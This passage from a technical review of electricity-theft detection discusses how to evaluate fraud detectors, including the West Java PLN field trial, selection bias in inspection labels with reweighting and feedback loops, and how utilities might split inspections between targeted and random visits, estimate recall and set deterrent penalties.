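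Albiero, Uyrá and colleagues, in *Employing Gradient Boosting and Anomaly Detection for Prediction of Frauds*, tested fraud prediction on inspections from CPFL Energia, a Brazilian distributor. They first split about 35,000 inspections into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Precision was 90% and recall 71%. On about 7,000 later inspections, precision fell to 82% and recall to 64%. The drop in precision means that wasted visits rose from 10 in every 100 to 18. Fraud made up 28% of both sets, so a change in the base rate can't explain the fall. For customers with no inspection history, precision fell more, from 81% to 66%.

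Random splits can overstate a detector's performance much more when the data contain near-copies. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) examined a dataset of attacks on power equipment and found that 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training set. Holding out whole recordings instead of single rows lowered the detector's F1 score, averaged over the classes, by 0.31. Splitting Irish smart-meter data by day carries a similar risk, because days from the same house can end up in both the training and test sets.

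Random splits don't always inflate results much. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), they raised the AUC by an average of only 0.023 over chronological splits on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. A single split by date can also mislead. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports a score of 0.96 on shuffled data and 0.80 on one later period, but scores on eight chronological tests ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) points out that researchers can also spoil a split by date if they use the test period to choose the detector's threshold.

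Researchers using the State Grid data can test a detector on customers it wasn't trained on, but they can't train it on earlier thefts and test it on later ones, because nobody outside the company knows which thefts came first.

### The West Java trial

A field trial avoids many of these problems because crews check in person. Haramaini, Fitri and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Stacking Ensemble Model with Multidimensional Features for Electricity Theft Detection*, describe what they believe is the largest such trial for a network without smart meters. They used records from January 2022 to July 2024 for 2,363,717 customers of PLN, Indonesia's state electricity company, in West Java. Some customers' meters were read manually each month, and other customers bought prepaid tokens.

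The detector used 14 features, including consumption, tariff, payment regularity, transformer load, line losses and population density. Two boosted-tree models each scored every customer, and a simpler model, logistic regression, combined the two scores. Haramaini and colleagues trained the detector on a random 70% of customers and tested it on the other 30%. About 4.2% of customers had a theft label.

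On the test set, recall was 94.5%, precision 79.3%, F1 0.863 and accuracy 98.1%. The main measure, PR-AUC, was 0.776, compared with about 0.042 for random guessing. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as the company works down the ranked list until it has found every thief.

The researchers then scored all 2.36 million customers and sent the 12,407 with the highest scores, about 0.5%, to PLN's inspectors. The inspectors confirmed theft at 8,933 of them, a precision of 72.0%. PLN's old rules had achieved 15.3% in campaigns that Haramaini and colleagues call comparable. At that rate, the same number of visits would have found about 1,900 thefts. The researchers estimated the recoverable revenue at 10.7 billion rupiah a year, assuming each thief costs the company 1.2 million.

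High precision here doesn't mean that PLN found most of its thieves. If 4.2% of customers steal, the campaign reached about 9% of them.

### How well the West Java result holds up

The comparison with the old rules wasn't randomised. The 15.3% comes from other campaigns, which may have covered different districts or gone further down their lists, where thieves are scarcer. Inspectors may also have searched harder at addresses chosen by a promising new system. PLN could have tested this by mixing names from both lists and sending crews who didn't know which list each name came from. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of 57 percentage points.

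The labels are a bigger concern. Haramaini and colleagues say their labels came from inspections, but they label all 2.36 million customers. Their test set contains 29,387 thefts, which implies about 98,000 in the full data. At the old hit rate of 15.3%, PLN would have needed about 640,000 inspections to find that many. Unless its earlier hit rate was much lower, well over a million customers are probably labeled honest only because nobody inspected them. Haramaini and colleagues acknowledge that the 4.2% theft rate is a lower bound and that thefts in uninspected areas may be missing, so the 94.5% recall is a share of only the thieves PLN already knew about.

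The paper also gives 12,407 as both the number of labelled inspections that made the training possible and the number of inspections in the field trial. That can't be the total number of labels, because the test set alone has more than twice as many thefts. If the two groups of inspections overlap, the trial partly tested the detector on cases it was trained on.

Even without that overlap, the list may have included known thieves. The researchers scored everyone in the dataset, including the roughly 98,000 customers with a theft label, and don't mention removing them. Those customers would tend to get the highest scores and could have filled the list of 12,407 nearly eight times over. Catching repeat offenders is useful, but it's much easier than finding new ones, and a list of past offenders might have done it without machine learning. Reporting how many of the 8,933 had an earlier theft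 on record would show whether this happened.

The field result is also lower than the test result, though we would expect it to be higher. In the test, the detector flagged about 4.9% of customers, and 79.3% of those flags were correct. Crews visited only the top 0.5% and confirmed theft by 72.0% of them, even though these customers should have been more likely to be thieves than flagged customers in general. Some known thieves may have stopped or hidden the evidence by then. A random split that inflated the test score would also produce this gap.

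Some of the test scores are inconsistent. LightGBM, one of the two boosted-tree models, has a reported accuracy of 95.1%, which is lower than the 95.8% that flagging nobody would achieve. But if 82% of its flags are right, they correct more mistakes than they add, so its accuracy must be higher than 95.8%. With its reported recall of 60%, its accuracy should be about 97.8%.

The combined detector's PR-AUC is almost identical to LightGBM's (0.7764 against 0.7761), yet its recall is 34 points higher and its precision only 3 points lower. These figures can all be correct only if its precision averages between 77% and 82% over the flagged part of the list. The customers it ranked as most suspicious would then be hardly more likely to steal than those just above the threshold, which is unusual. These inconsistencies make the test scores less reliable but do not affect the count of thefts, which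 came from visits.

Finally, this was only one campaign. A second would probably have a lower hit rate even if no thief changed anything, because crews would already have dealt with the most obvious cases. The rate could fall further if thieves adapted. The 72.0% is good evidence that most people on the first list were stealing, but PLN would need results from several more campaigns to know how long the advantage over its old rules lasts.

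### Questions to ask about a claimed accuracy

- What share of the test cases were thefts, and what would the precision be at the theft rate where the utility plans to use the detector?
- Does the error rate apply to a customer or to a single day of readings?
- Did an inspector confirm the thefts, or did a formula create them? Did anyone check the customers who count as honest?
- Did the test cases come from a later period than the training cases, and did the researchers set aside the test data before they did anything else?
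- How many addresses did crews visit, and how many of the thieves they found were already known?
- What did the old method find in the same months and districts, and did chance decide which method chose each visit?
- What was the hit rate in the next campaign?

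## Learning from inspections that are not a fair sample

Utilities rarely choose customers to inspect at random, so a detector learns mostly from those who were already under suspicion, but it has to score everyone.

### Why labels are scarce and skewed

Utilities never inspect most of their customers. Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017), in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, studied a Brazilian utility with 3.6 million customers and 820,000 inspection results. Crews had inspected some customers more than once, so the results covered only about 620,000 customers, or 17%, and the other three million had no label.

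Confirmed losses are even scarcer where theft is uncommon. *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes the labels from a Spanish region with more than a million customers. Almost 300,000 labels recorded no loss, and only about 10,500 recorded one.

Much of the skew arises because companies inspect the customers they suspect. Coma-Puig, Calvo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A case study of improving a non-technical losses detection system through explainability* that companies mostly visit customers whose consumption looks abnormal, so ordinary customers hardly appear in the data. Companies also return to repeat offenders, and to regions where earlier campaigns found many cases or where crews can work quickly, such as big cities.

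Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges release people who seem safe, so bail data mostly describe those people. Electricity theft data are skewed the opposite way, toward people who seemed guilty, because utilities inspect the customers they suspect.

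### Correcting for uneven inspections

Let *x* stand for everything the company has on record about a customer, *y* for guilt (1 for a thief, 0 for an honest customer) and *s* for selection (1 if the company inspected the customer, 0 if it didn't). The company knows *y* only where *s* = 1. It can correct for this if

P(*s* | *x*, *y*) = P(*s* | *x*).

This means that among customers with the same records, thieves and honest customers are equally likely to be inspected. The company may inspect every farm and hardly any flats, as long as it doesn't single out the guilty farms in some way its records don't show. When the condition holds, the selection bias is covariate shift.

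The survey by Glauner and colleagues gives the correction. Each inspected customer gets a weight of

*w*(*x*) = P(*s* = 1) / P(*s* = 1 | *x*),

which is the overall chance of an inspection divided by the chance for customers with those records. The share of inspected customers who have records *x* and guilt *y* is P(*x*, *y*) × P(*s* = 1 | *x*) / P(*s* = 1). Multiplying by the weight leaves P(*x*, *y*), their share among all customers.

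Suppose that 80% of a company's 100,000 customers live in the city, but 80% of its 10,000 inspections take place in the countryside.

| | City | Countryside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Inspections | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of an inspection | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Thefts found | 40 (2%) | 800 (10%) | 840 (8.4%) |
| Weight | 4 | 0.25 | |
| Weighted inspections | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
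| Weighted thefts | 160 | 200 | 360 (3.6%) |

The raw theft rate of 8.4% is more than twice the corrected rate of 3.6%. But the correction makes the estimate depend heavily on a few city inspections. If crews had happened to find 50 thefts in the city instead of 40, the corrected rate would have been 4.0%. Ten extra thefts in the countryside would have barely changed it.

Some detectors need the correction more than others. Glauner and colleagues point out that, with enough data, logistic regression depends only on how likely theft is for a given *x*, so uneven inspections don't bias it. A decision tree also depends on how common each kind of customer is in the training data. The result for logistic regression assumes that the model's formula matches the true relationship. If the formula is only an approximation, it will fit best where the company has inspected most.

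### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the chance of an inspection, so it doesn't work for groups that the company never inspects. Suppose the company in the example also serves 10,000 customers in a settlement its crews have never visited. Anywhere from none to all of them could be thieves, so the theft rate across all 110,000 customers could be anywhere from 3.3% to 12.4%. Very rare inspections are almost as bad. If a group of customers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a visit, each one inspected would get a weight of 1,000.

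A detector will still score people in the settlement by extending patterns it learned elsewhere. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation may be wrong. It focuses on cases where human experts all agree, since these are the ones that never get a label.

The correction also fails when inspectors act on information that the data don't record, such as a scorched meter box or a rumour from a neighbour. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) models this with unrecorded features *u*, which may influence the decision to inspect and also be related to guilt. Thieves can then be more likely to be inspected than honest customers with identical records, which breaks the condition above.

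Suppose unrecorded tips doubled the crews' hit rate in the city. The true theft rate there would be 1% instead of 2%, and the company-wide rate would be 2.8%, but reweighting by location would still give 3.6%. Hunches can also bias the estimate downwards, for example if crews avoid houses where they expect trouble.

More data of the same kind won't settle the matter, because every new label comes from an inspection chosen using the same hunches. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial identification when decision-makers use unrecorded information, meaning the data narrow the answer to a range. To get a single value, it assumes the same two requirements: that hunches play no part once the records are taken into account, and that every kind of customer has a real chance of selection.

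An older approach comes from economics. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* builds on James Heckman's 1974 sample selection model, which has one equation for selection and another for the outcome, and allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be related. A utility could use this model most convincingly if some factor affected who was inspected but had nothing to do with theft, such as a shortage of crews in one district.

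Differences between decision-makers can also help a company learn about customers it rarely inspects. Suppose it divides its customers at random between two planners. Planner A inspects 5% of hers and finds theft in 20% of those inspections, while planner B inspects 10% of his and finds theft in 14%. For every 100 customers, A finds 1 theft in 5 visits and B finds 1.4 in 10. If B inspects everyone A would have chosen and five more, those five extra visits yield 0.4 thefts, a rate of 8%. This gives the company a theft rate for the customers only B would inspect, but it still learns nothing about the 90% whom neither planner would visit.

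### The Brazilian study

Glauner and colleagues developed a way to measure how far a utility's inspections are from a fair sample. They marked each of the 3.6 million customers as inspected or uninspected and trained decision trees to predict from a customer's records which group the customer was in. The trees could do no better than chance if the utility had chosen customers at random, and their accuracy rises as the two groups differ more.

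They scored the trees with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If a tree correctly picks out *a* inspected customers, wrongly picks out *b* uninspected ones, misses *c* inspected ones and correctly leaves out *d* uninspected ones, the coefficient is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

The score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The researchers tried 100 versions of the tree on each set of records, tested each version on ten held-out parts of the data, and reported the highest average score.

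| Records that the trees used | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Location | 0.22 |
| Customer class, such as residential or rural | 0.16 |
| Number of wires | 0.14 |
| Meter type | 0.13 |
| Voltage | 0.07 |
| Contract status | 0.04 |
| All six | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.22 is modest. For example, a tree would reach it by picking out 60% of inspected customers and 32% of uninspected ones. Only location passed 0.2, the threshold the researchers took as a sign of covariate shift. That threshold is a rule of thumb from a software company's blog.

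The true skew is probably larger. The trees used six facts from the customer records and no meter readings, although falling consumption is one of the main reasons for an inspection. Each tree could also sort customers into at most 19 groups, but the customers lived in 19,026 neighbourhoods. When the researchers looked at smaller areas separately, the location skew tended to be stronger. The method would also miss any skew caused by hunches, because it compares only what the company has recorded.

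The study didn't use the inspection results, so it shows that the inspected customers were different but not how much this harmed a detector. Glauner, State and colleagues (2018) examined that question in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, using data on 150,700 inspected customers in Brazil. They calculated separate weights to correct for location, customer class and the share of customers with losses, then combined the weights with a harmonic mean, which keeps very large weights from dominating.

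Combining the weights by their harmonic mean is a compromise. Suppose a customer lives in an area that crews visit too often (a weight of 0.25) but belongs to a class they visit too rarely (a weight of 4). If area and class influence inspections independently, the correct combined weight is the product of the two weights, 1, but the harmonic mean gives 0.47.

The detector's AUC was 0.595 without weights. It rose to 0.644 with the correction for the share of losses, 0.714 after adding location and 0.740 after adding customer class. These are large gains, but all the test customers came from the inspected group, so the test had the same skew as the training data. If the researchers left the test data unweighted, making the training data resemble the whole population should have slightly lowered accuracy on that test, so it is unclear why the AUC rose. They planned to build an unbiased test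 set next.

### The Spanish system

The Spanish utility Naturgy, which distributes electricity to four million customers, has worked on a detector with the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya since about 2014. *Bridging the Gap between Energy Consumption and Distribution through Non-Technical Loss Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2019) describes the company's earlier inspections. It visited customers who had recorded no consumption for months, but it couldn't tell thieves from people with empty houses or holiday flats. It also revisited people it had recently caught, which often worked but taught it nothing about other kinds of theft.

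The new detector uses boosted trees trained on the results of earlier campaigns. In its best campaigns, precision reached 36% among customers under contract and exceeded 50% several times among people who had cancelled their contract but still had a meter installed. Coma-Puig and colleagues later linked the 36% to campaigns among customers with no recorded consumption, so it probably doesn't describe contract customers in general. Coma-Puig and Carmona acknowledge that the system did not consistently produce very successful campaigns. They attribute this partly to the skewed labels, and also to the rarity of theft and the shortage of labels in some areas.

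The skew in the inspection data affected which customers the detector chose. The first version scored all customers together and found losses only in certain groups, mainly people without a contract, even though about 90% of customers had one. Among people without a contract, it scored those in Madrid too high, because Naturgy had confirmed more losses there than in any other region. It also relied heavily on records of earlier visits, because repeat offenders made up so much of the data. Repeat offending was a real pattern, but the company already knew about it. In one model for Galicia, the most important feature was the customer's town, and none of the top ten described consumption.

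Ordinary testing didn't reveal these problems. Coma-Puig and Carmona note that any random sample of the labelled customers has the same biases as the rest, and that tests on held-back labels overestimated how well the detector would do in the field.

Giving more weight to under-represented customers, as the reweighting formula recommends, produced inconclusive results. Weighting can't help much where a group has almost no inspections or where crews chose addresses for reasons nobody recorded, and both are likely at a real utility.

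Segmentation worked better. The researchers trained one model for Madrid and another for the rest of Spain, and split customers similarly by contract, region and tariff. In a model that covers only Madrid, living in Madrid can't raise one customer's score above another's. But each model has fewer labels, and the one for Galicia can't use inspection results from Madrid. The skew within each segment also remains.

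The next change was to predict how much energy the company would recover from a customer instead of whether it would find a loss. A yes-or-no label counts a brief meter fault and a year of theft equally. Predicting kilowatt-hours gives more influence to larger losses, which are more likely to show in the readings. Coma-Puig and Carmona report that this version recovered more energy and learned more reliable patterns. It still learned only from inspected customers, and it gave less priority to small thefts.

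Large losses can have too much influence on the model because it minimises squared errors. In the region with about 10,500 confirmed losses, one customer accounted for 260,000 kWh, while the next largest loss was around 50,000 kWh and a typical customer uses about 3,500 kWh a year. If the model predicted 1,000 kWh for everyone, its squared error on that one customer would be as large as its combined squared error on more than 10,000 thefts of 3,500 kWh each.

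The researchers noticed this customer by examining Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. Suppose a model predicts 100 kWh for an average customer, 500 for one whose consumption has dropped, 300 for one whose meter readings are missing, and 1,100 for one with both. The drop adds 400 if we count it first and 800 if we count it after the missing readings, so its Shapley value is the average, 600. The missing readings get 400 by the same method, and the two values add up to 1,000, the difference between the predictions for the customer with both and the average customer.

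In the Spanish model, one feature recorded how long ago a technician had failed to complete a visit. It added about 25,000 kWh to one prediction, ten times its next largest contribution. The 260,000 kWh case caused this. The researchers cut that case's label to 66,000 kWh so that it would still be the largest but would not dominate the model. They also removed two features that added little.

On held-back labels, the energy recovered from the 200 highest-scoring customers rose 3%, from 249,243 to 257,039 kWh. The increase is roughly what two homes use in a year, so it could easily be luck. The stronger argument for the review is that the experts found a nonsensical pattern and could trace its cause.

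Coma-Puig and colleagues also report on a rule that removed customers whose high scores were mainly due to something other than consumption. In a simulated campaign of 42 visits, the rule raised the energy recovered per visit from 1,740 to 2,329 kWh. In a simulated campaign of 528 visits, it raised it only from 887 to 944 kWh. These tests also used past inspections. The rule depends on what the experts expect theft to look like, so it could remove a thief whose readings seem normal.

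### False and missing labels

So far the examples have assumed that an inspection reveals the truth. Bribes, threats and well-hidden theft can all lead to a thief being recorded as honest. If *m*(*x*) is the share of thieves with records *x* whom inspectors miss, and they never accuse an honest customer, the detector learns from a theft rate of

(1 − *m*(*x*)) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

If inspectors miss the same share of theft everywhere, all the measured theft rates shrink by the same factor and customers keep their order on the list. The order changes when some kinds of theft are easier to hide. A customer who tampers with the meter only at night, as some did in Puerto Rico, may pass a daytime inspection. The detector then learns to treat readings like that customer's as a sign of honesty.

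Reweighting can't correct false labels, and it can magnify their effect. Suppose the city crews in the earlier example missed half of the thieves they visited, while the rural crews missed none. The true rate would be 4% in the city and 5.2% overall, but the corrected estimate would still be 3.6%. Each false label from the city would count 16 times as much as a label from the countryside.

Some inspections produce no label because the technician can't reach the meter. Naturgy records each visit as fraud, a fault, correct or unknown. The unknown group includes customers who refuse access. Coma-Puig and Carmona leave these cases unlabelled, although they think many of them involve a loss.

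Suppose 100 out of 1,000 customers refuse access and crews find theft at 90 of the other 900 addresses. The recorded theft rate is 10%. If half of those who refused are stealing, the true rate is 14%, and none of those 50 thieves are in the detector's training data.

Failed visits may be a warning sign. Coma-Puig and colleagues looked at visits that technicians could not complete and that were made for reasons other than finding theft. About 2.4% of all labelled customers had one on record, compared with 12.8% of customers from whom the company recovered between 3,500 and 35,000 kWh and three out of four of those above that level. All these customers had a completed inspection at some point, so the figures are weak evidence about people who refuse every time. They are still a reason for a utility to keep failed visits as a feature, even when it can't use them as labels.

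Some researchers add uninspected customers to the training data and label them honest. Coma-Puig and Carmona considered doing this for selected customers because their labelled data included so few ordinary households. It would make the training data more representative, but any thief among the added customers would be mislabelled as honest, a problem known as contamination.

### How finds direct later inspections

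Retraining a detector on the thefts that crews find creates a feedback loop, because those finds influence where crews go next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this kind of loop for police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, and their model applies to utility crews with little change.

One model of predictive policing uses an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and send an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. They learn nothing that day about the other area.

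Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either area. Patrols should settle at an even split, but in this model the final split depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with *r* red and *k* black balls, area A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from the beta distribution with parameters *r* and *k*. Every split is equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, but if it starts with 100 of each, A almost always ends up with between 40% and 60% of patrols.

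If a visit has a 10% chance of a find in A and an 11% chance in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, but this could take extremely long. On average, B's count of finds grows roughly in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two rates. If each area starts with 100 finds, B's count would reach twice A's only after nearly three million visits. With rates of 2% in A and 10% in B, it would take about 2,300 visits.

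A utility wants its crews to find theft, so concentrating on B isn't necessarily a mistake. The loop becomes harmful if the early finds were misleading or if theft later moves to A, because few crews are there to notice. Unlike in the model, a real inspection can end a theft, so the hit rate in a heavily inspected area should fall, which would weaken the loop.

The urn goes wrong because it counts finds without adjusting for the number of visits that produced them. Naturgy's detector has used such counts, including the number of past losses in a customer's building, street and wider zone. In Brazil, Glauner and colleagues used the share of inspected neighbours who had a loss. This is safer because extra visits alone don't raise the share, but it is unreliable in areas with few inspections and undefined in areas with none.

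Their other neighbourhood feature is the share of customers whom crews had inspected. This share reflects the company's past suspicions, so a model that gives it a high weight may reproduce those suspicions.

Ensign and colleagues show that changing the data that go into the model can stop the runaway effect. The reweighting formula suggests one such change, dividing each find by the area's chance of a visit. Finds in rarely visited areas then count for more, so the totals reflect how common theft is instead of how often crews visited.

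Reports from the public also weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where officers go. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in the other area, A should get 48% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, A's share settles at 46% if reports and officers' finds carry equal weight, and at 38% if reports carry a tenth of the weight. Tip-offs could do the same for a utility if people report theft about equally readily in every area. An independent total for each line would be better, because it doesn't depend on people's willingness to report their neighbours.

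The evidence for runaway loops comes mainly from models and simulations. Ensign and colleagues describe a simulation in which a commercial system for predicting drug crime in Oakland kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. At utilities there are only signs of such loops, such as Naturgy's high scores for Madrid and the way companies tend to return to regions that produced good results.

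Some of Naturgy's practices work against the loop. The company tries to visit every geographical area periodically, avoids customers it has visited recently, and may accept a less profitable campaign if it uncovers losses in places with no previous cases. But it still chooses customers within each area partly by score, so only random inspections would give low-scoring customers a known chance of a visit.

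## Deciding whom to inspect and how many to choose at random

A company that inspects only its highest-scoring customers catches the most thieves this year but learns nothing about the thieves its detector misses. Inspecting some customers at random, regardless of score, can reveal some of those thieves. It also interrupts the feedback loop in which crews keep looking where they found theft before. But most random inspections find an honest customer, so the company has to decide how many it can afford.

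### Splitting 20,000 inspections

Suppose a company has a million customers and enough crews for 20,000 inspections a year. It inspects the 19,000 customers it most suspects and 1,000 chosen at random from all its customers. The random inspections find 20 thieves, which suggests that 2% of customers, or about 20,000, are stealing. With so few thieves found, the estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 13,000 to 31,000 customers.

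The 19,000 targeted visits find 5,700 thieves, a precision of 30%. The company would have known that figure anyway. Only the random visits let it estimate recall:

recall = targeted finds / (random hit rate × number of customers).

This comes to 5,700 out of 20,000, or about 28%, with a range of 19% to 44%. The Puerto Rican utility could have made the same calculation from its spot check, as long as it chose the meters at random.

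Making more visits random narrows the range, but inspectors find less theft. The loss is smaller than you would expect from the 30% precision, because the random visits replace those at the bottom of the company's list, where thieves are less common. The table is based on the assumption that inspectors would have found theft on 15% of the replaced visits.

| Random visits | Thefts found in all 20,000 visits | 95% interval for the theft rate | Range for recall |
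|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5,820 | 0.9% to 4.6% | 13% to 68% |
| 1,000 | 5,720 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 19% to 44% |
| 4,000 | 5,330 | 1.6% to 2.5% | 21% to 33% |

If a company increases its random visits from 250 to 1,000, it finds about 100 fewer cases of theft, but its estimate improves from nearly useless to rough. Increasing them again to 4,000 means finding almost 400 fewer still. If the company mainly wants to know whether it is catching a tenth of its thieves or half of them, 1,000 visits are enough.

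The company can also choose its random inspections only from the 981,000 customers who are not on the target list, since crews will visit the others anyway. If 1,000 random visits found 15 thieves, the company would estimate that it had missed about 14,700 thieves. Estimated recall would again be 28%, but the range would narrow to between 19% and 39% at no extra cost.

These intervals account only for chance in which addresses were drawn. If crews overlook a quarter of the thefts at the addresses they visit, the true theft rate is 2.7% and recall is 21%. Crews may also search less carefully when they know that a visit is random, so it is better not to tell them. If a customer refuses access, the company has to keep trying that address, because replacing it with an easier one would leave out the people most likely to be stealing.

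A sample of 1,000 is too small to show modest year-to-year changes reliably. The number of cases found would have to rise from 20 to about 35 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. Pooling several years helps, but it delays the warning.

About 14 of the 20 thieves found by random inspection will not have been on the target list. That is too few to retrain a detector on, but an engineer can look at each case and work out why the detector gave it a low score.

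### Getting more from the random visits

Tax authorities face the same choice. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some returns at random to help estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and each of those audits takes time away from a more promising one. An electricity company can reduce this conflict by giving suspicious customers a higher chance of inspection. It can still estimate total theft as long as every customer has some chance and the company records it. It then counts each theft it finds as one divided by that customer's chance of inspection. The same correction applies to uneven past inspections, but it is more reliable here because the company set the chances and doesn't have to guess them.

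Suppose the customers outside the target list fall into two bands by score.

| Band | Customers | Thieves | Finds if all have an equal chance | Finds if each band gets 500 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle scores | 100,000 | 6,000 | 6.1 | 30.0 |
| Low scores | 881,000 | 8,300 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Total | 981,000 | 14,300 | 14.6 | 34.7 |

Splitting the visits evenly between the bands more than doubles the number of thieves found. The margin of error on the number of missed thieves rises only slightly, from about ±7,300 to ±7,700.

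The company can't shift many more visits from the low band to the middle one. With 950 visits in the middle band and 50 in the low one, it would find about 57 thieves, but the margin of error on its estimate of all thieves would grow to roughly ±24,000. Each thief found in the low band would represent more than 17,000 in that estimate, and in most years the company would find one or none there.

### Ranking by money

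So far each theft has counted equally, although a company might prefer to recover as much money as possible. It would then rank customers by

expected return = chance of theft × amount recovered − cost of the visit.

Suppose a visit costs 60. A flat with a 60% chance of theft and 200 to recover has an expected return of 60 after the cost of the visit. A bakery with a 10% chance and 5,000 to recover has an expected return of 440, yet a list sorted by suspicion puts the flat first. A company that switches to sorting by expected return should expect its hit rate to fall while its income rises, so the hit rate alone is a poor way to judge its crews.

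The drawback is that small domestic thieves drop off the list. They still cost other customers money and can still start fires, and their numbers may soon grow if they notice that nobody inspects homes like theirs.

Britain had to settle this question when it designed a payment for energy suppliers that detect theft. Ofgem's *Tackling Electricity Theft* (2014) compared a flat payment per confirmed theft with a payment per unit of stolen energy. Ofgem expected the flat payment to make low-value, easily detected theft particularly profitable for suppliers to pursue and repeat offenders "lucrative", which would weaken suppliers' reason to prevent theft. Suppliers reported finding new tampering at between 8% and 50% of the previously tampered sites they inspected.

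A payment per unit favours cases like the bakery, but a supplier could earn more by letting a theft continue before detecting it. The supplier could also exaggerate the amount stolen, which is always partly a matter of judgement. Ofgem dropped this option, although three suppliers had preferred it, partly because cannabis farms steal a lot of electricity and are hard to find.

### What meters on lines and transformers add

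Inspecting customers chosen at random from the register gives an estimate of how many steal, but it misses people who take electricity without an account. An independent measurement of the total energy supplied to a line or transformer can show how much is missing, including what those people take.

The two measurements are most useful together. Suppose the company estimates from its random inspections that 20,000 thieves take 1,500 kWh a year each, or 30 GWh in all, but the independent totals add up to 60 GWh. The other 30 GWh might come from unregistered users, thefts that inspectors overlooked, billing errors, or a few very large thieves whom a sample of 1,000 would probably miss. If the independent totals also came to 30 GWh, the company could be more confident in both figures.

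Checking meters against an independent total requires an accurate estimate of heat loss. A transformer that serves 100 homes using 300 kWh a month each delivers 30,000 kWh. An error of 1% of that in the heat estimate equals one home's entire use, enough to mask a household hiding half of its consumption. Averaging over many months doesn't help if the estimate is wrong in the same direction every month. Records that assign a home to the wrong transformer create a false loss at one transformer and a false gain at the other. Theft through illegal prepaid tokens doesn't appear if the company compares the supply with metered energy instead of energy paid for.

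Even when the total is right, its cause may be uncertain. British gas companies had long assumed that most of their unidentified gas, which enters the network but can't be attributed to a customer, was undetected theft. Gordon (2019), in *Analysis of Theft vs Unidentified Gas by LDZ*, tested this by comparing unidentified gas with confirmed thefts in 13 regions. Because theft "will only be found where it is looked for", he first adjusted the theft counts for differences in how suppliers searched, though he had the data to remove only one of the two main biases.

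Regions with more adjusted thefts had more unidentified gas, and the relationship was statistically significant. Size alone did not explain this, since the northern regions had a lot of theft for their size and the southern and Welsh ones very little. But Gordon acknowledged that something else could vary across regions in the same way as theft. The result supports the assumption only modestly, because there were just 13 regions, one was a clear outlier, and the counts were still biased. Random inspections in a few northern and southern regions would have been a stronger test.

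### How large a penalty would have to be

Inspections may also deter people from stealing. Suppose a thief gains *g* a month and has a chance *q* of being caught in any month. Stealing stops being worthwhile when the penalty *F*, meaning everything a caught thief loses, reaches

*F* = *g* / *q*.

In the running example, the targeted visits catch about 28% of thieves in a year, or 2.76% each month if the risk is spread evenly. For a thief who gains 40 a month, the penalty has to be about 1,450 to offset the gain. A fine plus a bill for the stolen energy could plausibly come to that.

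Only random visits can catch a thief whose method leaves nothing for the detector to pick up. With 1,000 random visits a year among a million customers, the chance of being caught is 0.1% a year, or 0.0083% a month. To deter someone from stealing 40 a month, the penalty would have to be about 480,000, which no court would impose on a household for a theft of that size.

The true gap is probably wider, because the 28% is an average over all thieves, including those the detector misses. If it missed half of them, the other half would face a 57% chance each year, and a penalty of about 590 would be enough to deter them. The better the detector is at catching ordinary theft, the more a thief gains by switching to a method it misses.

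The company can't make enough random visits to deter theft. Even if it chose all 20,000 of its inspections at random, the penalty would still have to be about 24,000 to deter theft. With a penalty of 2,000, it would need 215,000 random visits a year, more than ten times its budget. Making 1,000 random visits deters almost nobody directly, so the case for them rests on what the company learns.

Independent totals offer a more efficient way to reach thieves the detector misses. Suppose the company moves another 1,000 visits from the bottom of its target list to the 100 transformers with the largest unexplained losses, which serve 10,000 customers, and chooses addresses there at random. Each of those customers then has a 10% chance of a visit in a year, and the necessary penalty falls to about 4,600, which is still high but a hundredth of what it was before.

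All this assumes that thieves know their chances of being caught, and they usually don't. A well-publicised raid can make the risk seem much higher than it is. The opposite seems to have happened in Britain, where Ofgem attributes the low perceived risk of stealing energy partly to the small number of prosecutions.

### What happens when both sides respond

The penalty calculation treats the inspection rate as fixed, but a company may inspect less when theft becomes rare. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In the simplest version, a customer decides whether to steal and a company decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. A visit costs the company *c* and recovers *R* if it finds theft.

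The customer steals if the chance of inspection is below *g* / *F*, and the company inspects if the share of thieves is above *c* / *R*. If theft were rarer than *c* / *R*, the company would stop inspecting and theft would return. If it were more common, the company would inspect everyone and theft would stop. The only stable outcome is an inspection rate of *g* / *F* and a theft rate of *c* / *R*.

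If a visit costs 60 and a typical recovery is 1,500, the theft rate settles at 4%. Doubling the penalty lets the company make half as many visits but doesn't change the theft rate, as long as the company doesn't keep the extra money. To reduce theft in this model, the company has to make visits cheaper or recover more from each one.

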